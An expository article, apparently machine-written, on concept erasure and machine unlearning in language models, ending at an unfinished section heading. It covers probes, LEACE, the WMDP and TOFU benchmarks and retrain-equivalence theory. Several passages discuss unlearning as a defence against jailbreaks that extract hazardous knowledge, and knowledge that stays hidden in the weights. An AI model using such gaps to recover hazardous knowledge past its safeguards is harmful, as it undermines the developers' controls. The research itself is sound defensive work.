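# Concept Erasure and Machine Unlearning: Does Removing a Representation Remove the Knowledge?

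## Two ways of removing something from a language model

Concept erasure and machine unlearning are methods for removing something from a trained neural network. Concept erasure edits the intermediate numbers a network computes from an input so that nobody can use them to predict a chosen attribute of that input, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Machine unlearning changes the network itself so that chosen data, knowledge or skills no longer affect it. Concept erasure grew out of research on fairness and interpretability, while machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to use unlearning to remove whole subjects from large language models, partly to make the models less dangerous.

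### From a question to an answer

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses this date as its example of a fact that a model either holds or does not, because no one can work out from general knowledge of history whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

When a language model answers a question, software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes information between the vectors and adds something to each one. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and if training has gone well, "1948" gets the highest.

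A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, are set during training, when the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the model predicts the next token better. After training, they stay the same whatever anyone asks. Deeb and Roger did most of their experiments on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which is a small model. The activations are the vectors that the model computes as it runs on a particular input. A question about the World Health Organization may produce activations that, by some middle layer, carry information about the organisation and its founding year, 1948. A request for a pancake recipe uses the same weights but produces quite different activations, and there is no reason for 1948 to appear in them. The founding year must therefore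 be stored in the weights, since nothing else persists from one question to the next.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and it can also teach new facts. For example, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on random names paired with random years of birth, because these facts could not have appeared in earlier training data. Most unlearning methods for language models are a kind of fine-tuning that aims to remove knowledge.

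To find out whether activations carry a piece of information, researchers train a probe. They run the model on many labelled inputs, record the activation vectors at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from those vectors. The simplest sort, a linear probe, computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible label and picks the label with the largest sum. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a linear probe to check models after unlearning. They trained it on half of a set of multiple-choice questions to pick the right answer out of four, scored it on the other half, and repeated this for every layer. Without the held-out half, a probe could score well by memorising the answers. One fact is therefore too little to train a probe on, and a probe for founding years would need activations from questions about many organisations.

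Unlearning requires the developer to specify a forget set, the data containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, the data containing the knowledge to keep. For the question above, the forget set might contain sentences with the founding year in various wordings, and the retain set might contain the founding years of other organizations and a large amount of ordinary prose.

The need for a retain set becomes clear from the crudest method, gradient ascent. Normal training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text, and gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Ragata and Zhao (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, show the trouble with a sentence in which Harry Potter introduces himself. Training against that sentence makes the boy wizard less likely, but it also damages the model's grasp of the words "my name is", which it needs everywhere. A common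 repair, known as gradient difference, adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the losses on the forget and retain sets. The minus sign trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, while the second term trains it to keep its loss on the retain set low. The coefficient α sets the weight of the second term. When α is zero, the method is gradient ascent on the forget loss alone.

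### Fairness, grammar and the origins of concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a concept erasure method of the same name, gives fairness and interpretability as the two purposes of erasure. Most of the researchers who developed concept erasure were not trying to make a model forget anything.

In fairness research, a classifier might guess a person's profession from a language model's activations on a text about them. If it recognises surgeons more reliably among men than among women, gender is probably influencing its guesses. Researchers measure this as a gap in true positive rates, the difference between the shares of male and female surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. Deleting "he" and "she" from the text leaves other clues to gender, so erasure transforms the activation vectors until gender no longer shows in them. The engineer then trains the profession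 classifier on the transformed vectors.

Interpretability researchers use the same operation as an experiment. To test whether a language model relies on grammar, they can erase the information about which words are nouns and which are verbs, let the model continue with the altered activations, and measure how much worse it predicts text. If its predictions get much worse, the model was using that information. *LEACE* reports a test of this kind that erases the information at every layer in turn.

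Both purposes rest on the same argument: a model computes its output from its activations, so if the activations carry no information about gender, the output cannot depend on gender. But nobody can test every way of reading a vector, so the method guarantees only that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. The paper says the argument holds only if the classifiers ruled out are expressive enough relative to the model, and a language model's layers can do far more with a vector than a linear classifier can. In defence of linear erasure, the paper cites interpretability research which found that networks tend to encode features linearly. This makes linear erasure a sensible bet, but falls well short of proving that the rest of the network cannot recover the concept in some other way.

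Concept erasure does not involve the model's weights. *LEACE* presents it as an advantage that erasure requires neither fine-tuning nor inspection of the parameters. Erasure is enough for a fair classifier, since it does no harm if the underlying language model can still tell men from women.

### From deletion requests to whole topics

Li and colleagues trace unlearning to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang and to the privacy laws of that period, first European and later Californian, which gave people rights over the data companies hold about them. A company that receives a deletion request can quickly remove a row from a database, but if it has already trained a model on that row, the row's influence remains spread through the weights. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical claimant as a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather a chatbot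 did not answer questions about them.

One clean way to remove something from a language model is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats this retrained model as the ideal that other methods try to approximate, and the requirement to match it is known as retrain equivalence. Retraining a large language model is prohibitively expensive. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA to lower the cost. The developer divides the training data into parts and saves copies of the model during training, recording which data each copy was trained on. When a deletion request arrives, the developer restarts training from a copy that was not trained on the deleted record. This guarantees that the record has no influence on the new model, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the method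 doesn't help with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

In 2023 the target of unlearning began to grow from specific records to whole domains of knowledge. Two Microsoft researchers, Eldan and Russinovich, tried to remove the world of Harry Potter from a language model. According to Ragata and Zhao, the procedure was to replace distinctive names with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), work out what a model not trained on the books would predict next, and fine-tune the real model on those predictions. It partly worked, but Maini and colleagues cite later work which found that the model still contained information about Harry Potter.

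The following year Li and colleagues applied the idea to biology and cybersecurity. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. If the model lacked the dangerous knowledge, even a successful jailbreak could not extract it. This use of unlearning is much more ambitious than a privacy deletion request, where the company knows which records to remove. For hazardous biology, the developer has only a sample, in this case a collection of research papers, and must hope that unlearning it also removes related knowledge. To succeed, unlearning must also withstand users who may be trying hard to recover the knowledge.

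### Two uses of "concept erasure"

Researchers in the two traditions have since borrowed each other's vocabulary. In the fairness and interpretability literature, concept erasure means editing activations. Researchers who work on diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step, use the same phrase for editing weights. Ragata and Zhao describe both the activation method and one that fine-tunes an image generator so that it stops producing a given artist's style, or nudity. To remove a style, the second method changes the weights through which the words of the prompt enter the calculation, which leaves other styles mostly unchanged. To remove nudity, it changes other weights, which has a broader effect that does not depend on the prompt mentioning nudity.

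The term "unlearning" has also broadened. Li and colleagues list the erasure of gender from activations among unlearning methods, and Qiu and colleagues include "inference-time" unlearning, which adjusts a model's inputs or outputs without changing its parameters. Because the labels do not reliably show what a method does, it is safer to check whether the parameters have changed. If they have not, whoever holds the model can switch off the edit and recover the original.

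### The benchmarks

Three sets of questions recur throughout the research on unlearning.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many of the questions come from freely available practice exams. Unlearning researchers use MMLU to check what a model has lost besides the knowledge they meant to remove.

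WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-choice questions written by specialists on topics close to hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions were chosen so that they reveal no sensitive information themselves. An early version of the paper by Li and colleagues lists 4,157 questions, while version 7 lists 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

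TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on this data, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, called the forget set. Because the authors are invented, researchers know that the model learned about them from the fine-tuning, and they can train a comparison model that never saw the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field.

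Experimenters score a model on MMLU and WMDP by ending each prompt with "Answer:" and taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model finds most probable as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on average. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a score of 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and estimated that experts would score about 90%. Ideal unlearning of hazardous knowledge would lower a model's WMDP score to 25% and leave its MMLU score unchanged.

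A model learns TOFU's facts late, through fine-tuning, whereas it learns virology during its original training. This difference affects how far TOFU's results carry over. Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

### What a failed probe leaves open

Suppose a developer has run an unlearning method on the year the World Health Organization was founded and on similar facts. The model now gives wrong years, and linear probes at every layer do no better than chance. Training may have erased the year from the weights, or the weights may still contain it and the model may only have learned to scramble its activations when asked this kind of question. In the second case, Deeb and Roger call the knowledge hidden. They count the year as removed only if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the organisation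 been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

A probe cannot check that directly, because it reads activations, which depend on the input as well as the weights. Another prompt or a little fine-tuning might produce activations in which the date shows up again. Concept erasure clearly leaves the knowledge in place, since the weights never changed and the model will answer 1948 as soon as someone turns the edit off. Unlearning does change the weights, so it is much less clear whether the knowledge is gone when no probe can read anything from the activations.

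## Concepts, facts and skills as things to remove

In concept erasure, a concept is a label whose value varies from input to input. Gender is one example, since one biography may describe a woman and the next a man. Whether a word is a noun is another. A fact, such as the World Health Organization's founding in 1948, stays the same whatever text the model is reading. A skill, such as long multiplication, is a procedure that a model applies to inputs it has never seen before. A model that can multiply will find the product of two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, so there is no list of answers for a developer to delete.

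Concepts, facts and skills also differ in where the information is. For a concept such as gender, the information comes from the input ("she", "her husband"), and the weights contain only the means of recognising it. A fact is stored in the weights, and the model retrieves it when asked. A skill is also in the weights, but probably shares much of its machinery with other skills. The boundaries are not sharp, since recognising gender is itself a small skill, and a model may have memorised that 7 × 8 = 56 or may work it out. Still, the kind of target largely determines which removal methods can have an effect.

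### Why a single fact has no label to erase

A linear probe can beat a constant guess only if the activations vary together with the label, at least slightly. Statisticians measure this with the covariance. If X is the activation vector and Z is the label, then

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X] · E[Z]

where E stands for the average over all inputs. The *LEACE* formula edits activations so that this quantity becomes zero. Now let Z be "founded in 1948", which has the same value c for every input. The covariance is then c · E[X] − E[X] · c, which is zero for any activations at all. In terms of probes, someone who always guesses "1948" is always right, so no probe can do better, and the model satisfies linear guardedness before anyone has touched it. An erasure method given this label would change nothing, and the model would still answer 1948.

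Anyone who wants to erase a fact from activations therefore has to erase a stand-in that does vary, such as the topic of the text. The engineer labels each text 1 if it is about the World Health Organization and 0 if it is not, and erasure makes the average activations of the two groups equal. This prevents linear probes from detecting whether a text is about the organisation, and it may well disrupt the model's answers on the subject. But the label does not include the year 1948, and an engineer who wanted to remove the address of the organisation's headquarters would use the same label. The edit also leaves in place the differences among texts about the organisation. A later layer could use these differences, or a non-linear trace of the topic, to retrieve the year from the model's unchanged weights.

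Another candidate is the answer letter, which Li, Pan and colleagues trained their probes to predict on WMDP questions. This label varies, so a probe can learn it and erasure can remove it. However, moving the answer 1948 from option B to option D changes the label without changing the fact. Erasing the letter hides the result of matching a recalled answer to the options but leaves the recall intact, so a model could fail the multiple-choice test and still write "1948" when asked the question without options.

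The founding year can also serve as a label across questions about many organisations. Erasure can then be applied, but it removes the concept of founding year for every organisation, including those in the retain set. Skills pose a similar difficulty. Every multiplication has its own right answer, so in practice the label tends to be "this text is an arithmetic problem", which again marks the topic rather than the skill.

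A developer can still change the weights, because gradient ascent requires only a sentence whose loss it can raise, not a label. Checking the result with a probe runs into the same difficulty as before. The probe has to predict something that varies, such as the topic or the letter, and its failure to do so is only indirect evidence about the year.

### Gender, race and toxicity

Gender in a biography is a textbook case for linear erasure. People who use a chatbot do not train probes, though; they ask it questions. Nag, Das and colleagues (2026), in *MPSelectTune*, argue that erasure from activations does not carry over directly to this setting, because a model's success at naming a concept depends strongly on the type of prompt, and because it is unclear how activations relate to that success. They fine-tuned the weights instead. Each prompt showed the model a few worked examples and then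 a biography, and asked for both the person's profession and the person's gender. Training rewarded the right profession and penalised the right gender, using the term

L_C = 1 − σ(L′)

where L′ is the ordinary loss on the gender answer and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once the gender answers are bad enough, the term is close to zero and training stops pushing. Plain gradient ascent would carry on.

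The experimenters used 12 types of prompt, which differed in the number of worked examples and the method of choosing them. They first trained on all 12, then trained further on only the type with which the model still identified gender most accurately. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, average accuracy on gender fell from 93.4% to 55.6%, where guessing would give about 50%, while average accuracy on profession rose from 89.5% to 99.8%. The MMLU score fell by one point. After the first stage, average accuracy on gender was 61.6%, but it ranged from 49.6% to 72.1% across prompt types, so a tester who used only the lowest-scoring type would have concluded that the concept was gone. The second stage reduced the highest figure to 62.7%.

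The results are less impressive for race, which the model had to guess from census records. Llama 2 guessed it correctly 57.6% of the time both before any fine-tuning and after unlearning. Fine-tuning without unlearning raised the figure to 71.2%. On this dataset, the method seems to have stopped the model from learning to predict race better, but to have removed little of its existing ability.

When a model gives the wrong gender for a biography that contains the word "she", the information is still in the prompt, and these accuracies measure only whether the model reports it. Fairness depends on whether gender influences the model's guess about profession. Nag and colleagues measured this on people who go against the stereotype, such as male nurses and female doctors, by comparing the model's accuracy with its accuracy when all the worked examples were of one gender. On Llama 2 the discrepancy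 fell from 0.132 to 0.011. But ordinary fine-tuning, which left the model naming gender almost perfectly, had already reduced it to 0.019, so most of the gain came from learning the profession task well.

One of their datasets pairs a school science question with a WMDP biology question and treats the biology as the concept to unlearn. The label is a letter from A to D, so the dataset uses the answer letter as a stand-in for the concept.

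Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared a concept with a body of knowledge more directly. The concept was toxicity, a label for whether a text is abusive. They trained a probe for it at several layers, used the probe's weights at layer i as a direction w_i, and fine-tuned the model to minimise the sum of (h_i · w_i)², where h_i is the activation vector at that layer for the last token of a toxic text. The sum is zero when the activation at each layer is at right angles to that layer's probe direction. For dangerous knowledge, they used a variant of RMU, which pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector.

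When the knowledge objective was applied to toxicity, it reduced toxic output by only 2–3%, while the probe directions reduced it by 6–24%. The paper's explanation draws on earlier studies of where models store facts and where they produce toxic language. The argument about labels gives a simpler reason to expect some difference, because toxicity supplies a direction to remove and a set of facts does not. The evidence is limited. It comes from four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and one of them rose only from 0.32 to 0.34 on a score that combines low toxicity with retained ability.

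### Facts that follow from other facts

A model that has forgotten who runs Tesla should also be unable to give the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breaking Chains* with chains of two to four linked facts. In most chains they unlearned a single link, then asked a question that spanned the whole chain. The clearest result came from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, after gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set. Its accuracy on the unlearned facts fell from 89.1% to 34.9%, but its accuracy on the multi-step questions fell only from 81.4% to 80.9%. Llama 3.1 provides weaker evidence because it still answered about two thirds of the direct questions correctly.

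Those figures record whether the correct answer was the model's top prediction. When Phi wrote its answers out, their overlap with the correct answers on multi-step questions halved, from 52.6 to 26.6. General damage probably explains most of this drop, because the overlap fell almost as far, from 53.8 to 30.8, on chains that contained no forgotten fact. The model can still access the knowledge, but the experiment cannot show that it does so by reasoning through the chain. It may instead have learned a direct association between Tesla and Pretoria.

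By 2026 researchers were trying to remove the supporting facts as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from Harry Potter. A model that no longer recalls that they are siblings can still infer it from their having the same parents. For each target fact, the method searches the model for chains of facts that imply it and discards the invalid ones. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every remaining chain, it then picks the one in which the model has the least total confidence. Removing one child's link to the parents is enough to break the Weasley chain.

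The experiment covered 100 target facts. The table gives the results for Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights, under an unlearning method that also trains on a retain set. The first column of numbers shows how much unlearning weakened the supporting chains, and the second shows the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| What the developer unlearned | Chains weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | MMLU | Reasoning test |
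|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 | 0.778 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 | 0.662 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.744 |

Removing everything that supports the targets badly damages the model's knowledge of the surrounding story but barely changes its MMLU score. The cut does less damage but leaves more of the chains intact. The measure is also limited because it tracks the model's confidence in the supporting facts without testing whether the model can still infer the target. A chain counts as fully broken once the model gets any one fact on it wrong, so collateral damage raises the score. On another model, Qwen3.5, average performance fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200.

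A model can infer even the founding year of the World Health Organization if it knows that the organisation turned 50 in 1998. How much a developer has to remove to erase one fact therefore depends on what else the model knows.

The opposite failure also occurs. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a model that, after unlearning, still labelled two statements as true but no longer identified one as the explanation for the other.

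How a model first learned a fact also affects how well it can be unlearned. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and varied only the wording. Some models saw each fact in one sentence, some saw several paraphrases, and some saw paragraphs that mixed many facts about a person. Paraphrases made later unlearning as good or better in 44 of 48 comparisons. Mixed paragraphs made it much harder. For one dataset, most scores were close to 0.5, the value at which the targeted facts and the others disappear at the same rate. Rebuilding the paragraphs from single-fact sentences raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14. The study tested only fine-tuned facts, but encyclopedias and news articles mix facts in much the same way, so knowledge from a model's original training may well be harder to remove.

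### Mathematics, Python and seven languages

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove whole skills without any training. Both of their methods act on the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, and start by recording how the neurons there respond to examples of the skill.

Neuron Adjust treats each neuron on its own. It fits one bell curve to the neuron's values on the skill to forget, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f, and another to its values on a skill to keep, with μ_r and σ_r. If a new value v fits the forget curve better, the method will probably replace it with

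v′ = μ_r − σ_r · (v − μ_f) / σ_f

A value two standard deviations above the forget mean thus ends up two standard deviations below the retain mean. Key Space Detection draws a box around the activations that the skill produces across all the neurons in a layer. If a query's activations fall inside the box, the software stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid."

The experimenters tested Key Space Detection and Neuron Adjust on school mathematics problems and Python exercises, with models of 2 to 70 billion weights, and on reading comprehension in seven languages. In most tests, Key Space Detection cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and performance elsewhere by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust was less selective. It could remove English, Spanish or Hindi with little effect on the other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also lowered performance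 in at least one other language.

Key Space Detection, however, doesn't remove anything from the model. It leaves the weights unchanged, detects the topic of a query by whether its activations fall inside the box, and refuses those that do. Li, Sun and Weng point out that the method cannot harm queries that fall outside the box, but this also means that a mathematics problem whose activations fall outside it gets its usual answer. They also acknowledge that a developer can only target a skill that some dataset captures. A narrower target may be easier to define. For example, Qiu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, a method by Cheng and Amiri for removing a model's ability to use a specific software tool.

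### Can a skill come apart from general ability?

Programming draws on arithmetic, logic and English, and a developer who removes it presumably wants to keep all three. Li, Sun and Weng found neurons that responded to both programming keywords and numbers. When they tried to remove coding but keep mathematics using an older method that deletes neurons, the model produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of its neurons. Unlearning can damage reasoning even when reasoning is not the target. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every weight-changing method it tested lowered general reasoning on every split of the data.

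What counts as successful removal is unclear. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two goals. Untraining means retrain equivalence for the particular examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their sense, aims for the model that would have resulted from training without any example of the behaviour, and the forget set is only a sample of those examples. They concede that nobody may be able to list them all. Even a model that never saw an example might perform the behaviour to some extent, because it can generalise from the rest of its training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", makes a related point about "derived capabilities", such as a way of reasoning that a model picks up from worked solutions and applies far beyond them. A model's refusal to answer the forget-set questions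 is poor evidence that it has lost such a capability.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small language models on chess games but left out the training signal for one skill, replying to check. The models still saw those replies as part of the game but were never trained to predict them. The resulting model lacked the rule that a player must answer a check, and put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Yet its top choice among the legal replies matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance. Models trained only on games without any checks did about as well, so the ability to judge which reply is good had come from the rest of chess.

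The gap in skill grew during training. At equal skill on the rest of the game, the model untrained on checks had odds of a legal reply that were about 13% of the normal model's early in training and about 1.4% later on. But it learned the missing skill quickly. Once training on checks resumed, the first million tokens, 0.9% of what a new model would need to reach a set level of legal play, moved a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check. To test whether the same models would learn any new rule as easily, Marosi and Antal taught them a scrambled version of the rule that was equally hard for a new model. This took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true rule, so the models were specifically prepared for the skill they lacked.

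These models never learned the skill, so they do not show what unlearning does to a model that has it. But they suggest that a developer whose unlearned model matched them perfectly would have removed the rule about check and kept the judgement that makes the rule quick to learn. Removing that judgement too would make the model worse at chess.

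## Three tests of successful removal

A developer who claims to have removed something from a model might mean that no linear probe can read it from the activations (linear guardedness), that the model matches one trained without the forget set (retrain equivalence), or that nobody can recover the knowledge (elicitation resistance). A model can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two.

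### Linear guardedness

Let X be the vector of activations at some layer and Z the label, such as the gender of the person in a biography. A linear probe computes the scores b + WX, one for each class, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. If W is zero, the probe makes a constant guess, with the same scores for every input. *LEACE* defines X as linearly guarding Z when, for every loss that is convex in the scores, no choice of W and b gives a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss of an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their separate losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

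The main theorem in *LEACE* is that guardedness holds if and only if every class has the same mean activation:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

If the class means are equal, the probe's average score over the inputs of class i, b + W · E[X | Z = i], is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, replacing the probe's varying scores with this average cannot raise the loss. The average is a constant guess, so the probe cannot beat the best constant guess. If one class has a different mean from the rest, a tester can lower the cross-entropy by starting from the best constant guess and changing the probe's weights slightly, so that the score for that class rises in the direction of the difference.

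Equal means are a weak requirement. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, x = (a, b), each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Let the label be whether ab = 1. The points where ab = 1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the points where ab = −1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard the label, but multiplying a by b recovers it without error. A neural network can also recover it with only two hidden neurons by computing |a + b|, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ.

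Guardedness ensures that any linear score has the same average in every class. If a hiring program computed a linear score from activations that guard gender, men and women would have the same average score, but the program could still select them at different rates. In the four-point example, the score a + b averages zero in both classes, but only (1, 1) scores above 1, so a cut-off at 1 selects half of one class and none of the other. That cut-off classifies three of the four points correctly, while guessing the same class every time gets two right. This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of errors is not a convex loss. A probe trained with cross-entropy on these points would learn W = 0 and perform at chance.

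He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a failed linear probe is no evidence of removal if the tester trains and scores it on the data used to fit the *LEACE* edit. The edit makes the class means equal on that data, which guarantees that the probe fails. On new data, the means may not be exactly equal.

A guarded label can also be readable within a subgroup. Someone who already knows that a = 1 can read the label directly from b. He and colleagues studied a medical case of this. A hospital might want to share an image model's activations on chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung, without disclosing which patients had a chest tube. After the experimenters erased the tube label with *LEACE*, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

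Guarding the tube label within each diagnosis as well would make the data useless to a linear detector. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations of patients with and without a collapsed lung, and suppose that neither mean depends on the tube. If a share π₁ of the patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, and a share π₀ of those without a tube, then the means of the two tube groups differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

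Tubes and collapsed lungs tend to occur together, so π₁ and π₀ are not equal. The difference can then be zero only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear probe can detect the collapsed lung either.

Later computation can recover a guarded label too. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that when a classifier is trained on erased activations for a different task with more than two classes, its predictions can leak the erased concept completely. In the four-point example, a classifier can identify the corner every time by computing a linear score for each corner and picking the highest. A second classifier can then look up whether ab = 1 at that corner. The later layers of a language model could do something similar.

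Ruling out every possible reader requires X and Z to be statistically independent. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents an erasure function that guarantees this when the activations take finitely many values and the engineer knows their distribution. That distribution may be hard to estimate for real activations. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all non-linear readers without destroying other information is infeasible unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose, because the label could be present in encrypted form.

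### Retrain equivalence

Retrain equivalence concerns the influence of particular training data. Let θ_u be the model after unlearning and θ_r a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance between them over m test inputs as

d(θ_u, θ_r) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θ_u, x_i) − Pred(θ_r, x_i)‖²

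and require it to be at most some small tolerance ε.

This version compares only predictions. Training also involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so retraining twice on the same data usually gives two different models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore takes the whole distribution of retrained models as the target. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, require the distribution of unlearned models to be close to the one that results from retraining, so that even someone who inspects the weights can hardly tell which procedure the developer used. Because an algorithm that ignored its input and always produced the same useless model would pass this test, they also require the algorithm to leave the model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to forget.

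If a model passes, the forget set has no detectable influence on it, which is what someone making a privacy request wants. But the model may still know the same facts from the retain set. If the forget set is one article about the World Health Organization, and a thousand articles in the retain set say it was founded in 1948, the retrained model will give 1948 as the founding year, and so should the unlearned one.

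Checking the condition is difficult because a developer who had the retrained model would have no need to unlearn. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects that this reference model is either unknown or impossible to audit. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that different datasets can produce the same model, so a company could leave its model untouched and correctly claim that training without the deleted record could have produced it. The paper concludes that a company can only demonstrate which algorithm it ran. An auditor would then have to inspect the procedure rather than the finished weights.

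### The impossibility result

Yu and colleagues argue that if a model was trained in stages, no unlearning method that is both local and path-independent can guarantee retrain equivalence. They call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is local, but gradient difference is not, because its second term uses retain data. A method is path-independent if the developer can apply it without knowing the order in which the model learned its data.

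The proof covers gradient ascent in linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Two models train on the same datasets, A and B, in opposite orders. Each stage fits the new data while keeping the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples, with inputs X_U and answers y_U, by repeating the step

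θ ← θ + (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ (X_U θ − y_U)

where η is the step size. Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels y_U. The difference Δ between their weights after t steps is therefore

Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ_0, where M = (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ X_U

Each step multiplies the difference between the two models by a number greater than one in the directions spanned by the forget-set inputs and leaves it unchanged in all other directions. If the growth is 10% per step, the difference in the forget-set directions increases more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The models' predictions on test inputs also diverge exponentially. Once the distance d between the two models exceeds 4ε, they cannot both be within ε of the same retrained model.

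The theorem alone would not worry a practitioner much. Gradient ascent on squared error has no natural stopping point, so running it for long enough will take any model far from a sensible target, whatever its training history. It is more important to know whether training history affects the result within the few steps that developers use, and Yu and colleagues tested this on language models.

The experimenters fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages that taught them to follow instructions, answer questions about TOFU's invented authors, solve school mathematics problems and refuse unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept the same order. The experimenters then made the models unlearn the refusals. Without the refusal stage, all four training sequences are identical, so apart from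 chance there is only one retrained model to match for each original model.

Besides gradient ascent, the study used two variants, NPO and SimNPO, which push less hard once the unwanted answer has become unlikely. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal stage had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. Forgetting was slowest after a final refusal stage in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. On the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In some cases, two models diverged despite starting with nearly identical predictions, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome by testing the model beforehand.

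The order of training also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a separate experiment, a smaller Llama model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer, along with a refusal, in six orders. Unlearning one wording suppressed the other in two of the six orders. In the remaining four, only the targeted wording became less likely.

The experimenters compared the unlearned models with one another but did not measure their distance from a retrained model. Their results suggest that the four cannot all match it, but do not show how far each is from it. The experimenters also make no claim about methods that use retain data, which include many of those in practical use. A developer who wants retrain equivalence can use such a method, or keep records of the training history, as SISA does.

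Radić and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on training order. They study methods whose only inputs are the trained model and the forget set. For example, a program might learn a fever threshold by taking the lowest temperature among patients labelled ill. One hospital has ill patients at 38, 39 and 41 degrees, and another has them at 38, 40 and 41, so the program learns a threshold of 38 at both. If the patient at 38 degrees asks for deletion, retraining gives 39 at the first hospital and 40 at the second. But the unlearning method receives the same model and the same request both times, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong for at least one hospital.

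The remedy is for the model to store more about its training data. An ordinary threshold learner trained on n of N possible points retains about log(N/n) bits of information about them. To handle any request to delete up to m points, it must retain on the order of m · log(N/n) bits. This extra storage is awkward when the purpose of deletion is privacy.

### Elicitation resistance

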